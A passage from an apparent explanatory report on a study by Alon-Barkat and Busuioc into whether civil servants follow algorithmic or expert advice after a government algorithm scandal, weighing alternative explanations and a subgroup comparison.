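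Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants were reacting to the scandal, and a third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. But no civil servants took part before the scandal, so the differences could also come from their training or jobs. They may also have wanted to appear fair, because they answered through a panel linked to the government while discrimination by officials was in the news.

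One comparison gives some support to the researchers' explanation. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent followed the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this group still followed the experts more often, as the other participants did, and those who knew about government algorithms may have distrusted them before the scandal.
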